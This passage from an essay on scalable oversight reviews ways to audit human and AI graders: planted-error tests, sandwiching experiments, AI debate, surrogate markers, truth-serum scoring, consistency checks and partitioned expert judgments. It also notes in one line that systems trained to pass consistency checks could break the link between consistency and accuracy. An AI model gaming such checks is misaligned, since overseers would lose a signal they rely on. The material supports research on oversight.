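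Medical journals have tested their own reviewers this way. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper and sent it out for review. The 221 reviewers who replied found two errors on average, and according to *The Peer Review Process* nobody found more than five. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or making reviewers sign their reports, made no detectable difference.

Schroter and colleagues later ran a larger experiment with three reports of randomised trials, adding nine major and five minor errors. The journal invited 607 reviewers, who found an average of 2.6 major errors, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports averages of about 2.6 to 3 for the three papers, with at least 418 reviewers for each. Training doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer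 review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reviews, though results varied widely between trials.

A reviewer who spots one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop looking, so reviewers who find an average of 2.6 out of nine planted errors wouldn't necessarily let 71% of bad papers through. A planted-error test therefore has to record the verdict as well as the list of faults.

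Tests with AI-written text have also found high false approval rates. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, which suggests a false approval rate of 65% to 75%. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

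Training in AI didn't keep physicians from being misled by false advice in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. After a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. Across all six cases, those physicians' leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the false advice lowered accuracy on them by about 29 percentage points. The effect on physicians who read the advice was probably larger, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

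Graders do better when someone warns them and the errors are large. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) secretly changed some of an AI system's scores for teaching videos by at least two points on a five-point scale, then showed the scores to 12 experienced teachers and told them to verify them. The teachers agreed less with a changed score than with a sound one in about 77% of comparisons.

Dong and colleagues changed 34 scores but dropped eight from the analysis, either because the experts had no clear consensus about the right score or because spotting the mistake required knowledge from outside the video. That was reasonable, because an auditor can't mark a grader wrong without knowing the right score. But these kinds of cases are the ones that most resemble unresolved questions.

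Auditors can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors a grader has missed. Suppose an auditor plants 20 errors in a batch of AI-written reports, and the grader catches 12 of them along with 30 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the grader also caught about 60% of the real errors, so the batch contained about 50 and the grader missed about 20. Real errors are often harder to spot because nobody designed them to be checkable, in which case the grader missed more. The test can't show how graders handle kinds of errors that the auditor didn't think of.

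### Withheld answers

An auditor can also test graders on questions that experts can answer but the graders can't. The graders judge the AI's output without the experts' help, and the auditor then scores those judgments against the experts' answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment of this kind, based on a 2021 proposal by Cotra. The design is called *sandwiching* because the AI's ability lies between the graders' and the experts'.

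Bowman and colleagues asked participants multiple-choice questions from specialised exams and questions about a 5,000-word story they had only five minutes to consult. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
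| Experts or unhurried readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People assisted by the AI were more accurate than the AI alone or people without it, which seemed encouraging for oversight. But the figures come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group who had done far better than the rest without help. They also revealed the right answer after every question, so participants could learn when to trust the assistant. Overseers of unresolved questions don't get that feedback. But participants' accuracy hardly improved over the session, so the feedback may not have mattered much.

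The participants were also overconfident. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

A more basic problem is that people can beat the AI without being able to judge its answers. Suppose the participants knew 43% of the exam answers and guessed the rest from four options, which would produce the 57% they scored alone. If they had answered the questions they knew and copied the AI on the others, they would have scored about 80% (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.656), more than the 75.4% they achieved. This assumes that they could tell which answers they knew, and that the AI's 65.6% accuracy would hold on the other questions.

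Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found some support for this explanation. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to be right than those who exchanged one or none, though this may be because people asked more about harder questions. But when Recchia and colleagues ran their own experiments on topics that few participants knew, people with the AI did no better than the AI alone. If overseers add only what they already know, they will add less as AI systems learn more.

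Debate may help non-experts judge more accurately. Two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic passenger planes. Each person judged one question before and after reading a debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

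Based on the percentages, the debate group had about 92 judges and the adviser group about 80. The debate group's final accuracy was nine points higher, which could easily be due to chance. Much of the apparent advantage comes from the debate group's low starting point. Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate helped people with a different question on the same topic. They describe the benefit as carrying over, but the rise in accuracy from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant.

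Replacing the human judges with AI gave mixed results. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

The design isn't limited to factual questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without software expertise direct an AI system, and experts judge how closely the result matches what those people wanted. But the design still needs experts who can recognise a good answer. If the experts share a false belief with the graders, they will count the graders' mistakes as successes. The test also can't measure how graders perform on questions too hard for any expert.

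### Early signs of a later outcome

For questions that resolve very late, an auditor can use a surrogate outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out when an early marker can stand in for the real outcome of a medical treatment. The marker has to predict the outcome, and it has to capture the treatment's whole effect. Among patients with the same marker value, those who had the treatment and those who didn't must then do equally well:

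P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker).

The frequency of extra heartbeats after a heart attack is a notorious example of a marker that failed this condition. Patients who have many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported a randomised trial in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs reduced the extra beats but also caused deaths in a way that the marker didn't capture.

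In an audit of graders, the grade takes the place of the treatment. Suppose grades correlate at .3 with an early marker, and the marker correlates at .5 with the final outcome. If the grade carries no information about the outcome beyond what the marker captures, grades correlate with the outcome at .3 × .5 = .15. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from −.68 to .98. The auditor therefore needs a reason to believe the assumption, such as evidence from past cases with known final outcomes.

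Several markers together may capture more of the effect than one. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) use older data to predict the long-term outcome from several short-term ones, and use the prediction in place of the real outcome. They tested this on a job-training experiment in California. Employment rates from the first year and a half were enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. The method assumes that the link between early and late outcomes hasn't changed since the older data was collected, which is doubtful when AI systems change every few months.

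A software company could use bugs, complaints and rewrites in the first three months to predict how much work a change will cause over five years. This prediction would miss a security flaw that causes no trouble until someone exploits it. Markers based on people's reactions can also share the graders' biases. If graders and readers both prefer long answers, reader satisfaction will match the grades whether or not the answers are right.

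### Scoring graders against other people

Some methods use other people's answers in place of an outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked forecasters to predict the median forecast of another skilled group and rewarded them for getting close. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and reach sensible conclusions, their best strategy is to work out the answer themselves. On questions that did resolve, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the events.

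Suppose the other group's median estimate of the chance of a nuclear war this century is 4%. If the penalty is the squared difference from that median, a forecaster who says 5% loses 0.0001 and one who says 30% loses 0.0676. These penalties are the same whether the true risk is 4% or 30%, so a forecaster who has noticed a danger everyone else overlooked does best by ignoring it and answering 4%.

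The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec (2004) proposed in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*, is kinder to people with unusual knowledge. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

log(actual share ÷ predicted share),

where the predicted share is an average (the geometric mean) of everyone's predictions. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Answers that turn out to be more common than people expected score well.

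Suppose 100 graders judge an AI-written summary that contains a serious error:

| | Approve: actual and predicted share | Score | Reject: actual and predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many graders spot the error | 60%, 75% | −0.22 | 40%, 25% | +0.47 |
| Almost nobody spots it | 90%, 85% | +0.06 | 10%, 15% | −0.41 |

In the first case, the graders who spotted the error expected to be outnumbered, so rejection was more common than predicted and scored higher even though most graders approved. *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes the same effect when people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many wrongly say yes, but those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect others to get it wrong. In the second case, so many graders shared the error that those who approved scored higher than the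 few who were right.

The truth serum is mainly meant to encourage honesty, and an honest grader can still be mistaken. Some evidence suggests that it does encourage honesty. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists and promised some of them larger donations to charity for answers that the truth serum scored as more truthful. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others.

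Experts can widely share the same errors. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 web design specialists predicted which of two versions of a page had done better in each of 50 real experiments. They agreed fairly well (kappa = 0.53) but were right only 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. Their most confident answers were no more accurate. With only 50 pairs, the plausible range allows for some skill, but not much.

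With a kappa of 0.53 and two about equally common answers, any two of these experts would agree roughly 76% of the time. An auditor who scored them against one another would therefore think the experts were right about three quarters of the time, when they were no more accurate than a coin toss. By the paper's calculation, the 15 experts were equivalent to fewer than two independent opinions.

### Verdicts that contradict one another

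If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that one party will win an election and a 60% chance that it won't, we can tell before the election that at least one of the numbers is wrong. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) generated sets of logically related questions, put them to AI forecasters and measured how far the answers conflicted by the profit a trader could make from the conflict. In the election example, a trader who sold a $1 bet on each result for 60 cents would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whichever result occurred.

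The conflict also makes the forecasts less accurate, whoever wins. Their average Brier score is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26 either way, and lowering both to 50% would improve it to 0.25. Paleka and colleagues found that AI forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved, so the checks gave an early indication of accuracy. That link may weaken if developers train systems to pass the checks.

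Contradictions can reveal bad verdicts as well as bad probabilities. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found an AI bail judge that denied a defendant bail but granted it when the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. We can tell that something is wrong without knowing how the defendant would have behaved.

An auditor can check human graders by giving them the same output twice, a few weeks apart and with small changes in wording or order. If a grader reverses their verdict on 20% of the repeated outputs, one verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 10% of all verdicts on repeated outputs are wrong. The true error rate may be higher, because graders can be consistently wrong. A grader who approves every long answer will be perfectly consistent, and so will a forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance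 and its opposite a 90% chance when the event is almost certain.

Graders can also use contradictions themselves to catch an AI's mistakes. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people ended up right in 72 cases where the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of those cases, they had gotten the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. This will help less with an AI that makes mistakes but never contradicts itself.

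### Experts who each rule out one answer

Some questions span too many fields for any one expert to answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgments.

For each multiple-choice question, the auditor picks one of the K options at random and asks the expert in that field whether it is correct. If the expert says no, the auditor checks whether the AI chose the option that the expert ruled out. If q is the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out option, then

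accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

With four options, a wrong answer will match the ruled-out option a third of the time. An AI that is wrong on 30% of questions will choose a ruled-out option on 10% of all questions, so q is 90%, and the formula gives its accuracy as 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The same calculation works for a human generalist's answers, so it can also test graders who choose between fixed options.

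A judgment that rules out one option provides less information than one that gives the right answer, so an auditor needs more of them for an equally precise estimate. The auditor needs almost four times as many at 70% accuracy with four options, and 71 times as many at 20% accuracy with 16 options.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. On medical exam questions, 300 ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 92.7%, which matched the AI's accuracy on the full set. The method did much worse on a task that involved sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Its estimate there was 10.8%, with a standard error of about 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19.4%.

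Yin and colleagues simulated the experts in these tests by generating judgments from the known answers, so the experts never made a mistake. If real experts wrongly ruled out the correct answer in 10% of the cases where it lies in their own field, the estimate for an AI that is 70% accurate would fall to about 64% with four options. If the AI also failed on exactly those cases, the estimate would be too high instead. The method also can't detect that the correct answer is missing from the list of options, because every expert could then truthfully say no.

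### Rechecking old verdicts with better tools

In mathematics, a *proof assistant* checks proofs more strictly than human reviewers do. This program accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. Mathematicians can use a proof assistant to test verdicts that referees gave years earlier.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. A panel of 12 referees spent about four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't verify everything. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) later confirmed the result with proof assistants. If we count that confirmation as the outcome, the referees' Brier score was 0.0001, but one theorem can't show whether referees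 who say 99% are usually right.

In another check, Gouëzel was using a proof assistant to verify a 2013 paper by Shchur on the geometry of curved spaces when he found a gap in the main proof, which the journal's reviewers had accepted. Gouëzel and Shchur (2019), in *A Corrected Quantitative Version of the Morse Lemma*, repaired the gap and verified the new proof by computer. The theorem was true even though the reviewers had accepted a flawed proof of it, so an auditor would need to decide beforehand whether to judge reviewers on the validity of the proof or the truth of the theorem.

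Neither case provides an error rate, because mathematicians choose which proofs to formalise and often pick famous or doubtful ones. A proper audit would take a random sample of papers that referees had accepted or rejected and try to formalise them all. A failed attempt wouldn't prove that a paper was wrong, since the person or AI system doing the work might have got stuck. A proof assistant also can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so people still have to.

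Most verdicts have no equivalent of a proof assistant, but better tools can still find old mistakes. The AI-assisted audits of PHP found them in code that people had approved years before. The same approach may work for testing the caseworker who approves a summary of 2,000 pages. If the organisation keeps the files, the summary and the verdict, a future AI system could compare them at little cost. It would catch invented facts and wrong dates more reliably than the omission of a fact whose importance both it and the caseworker missed.
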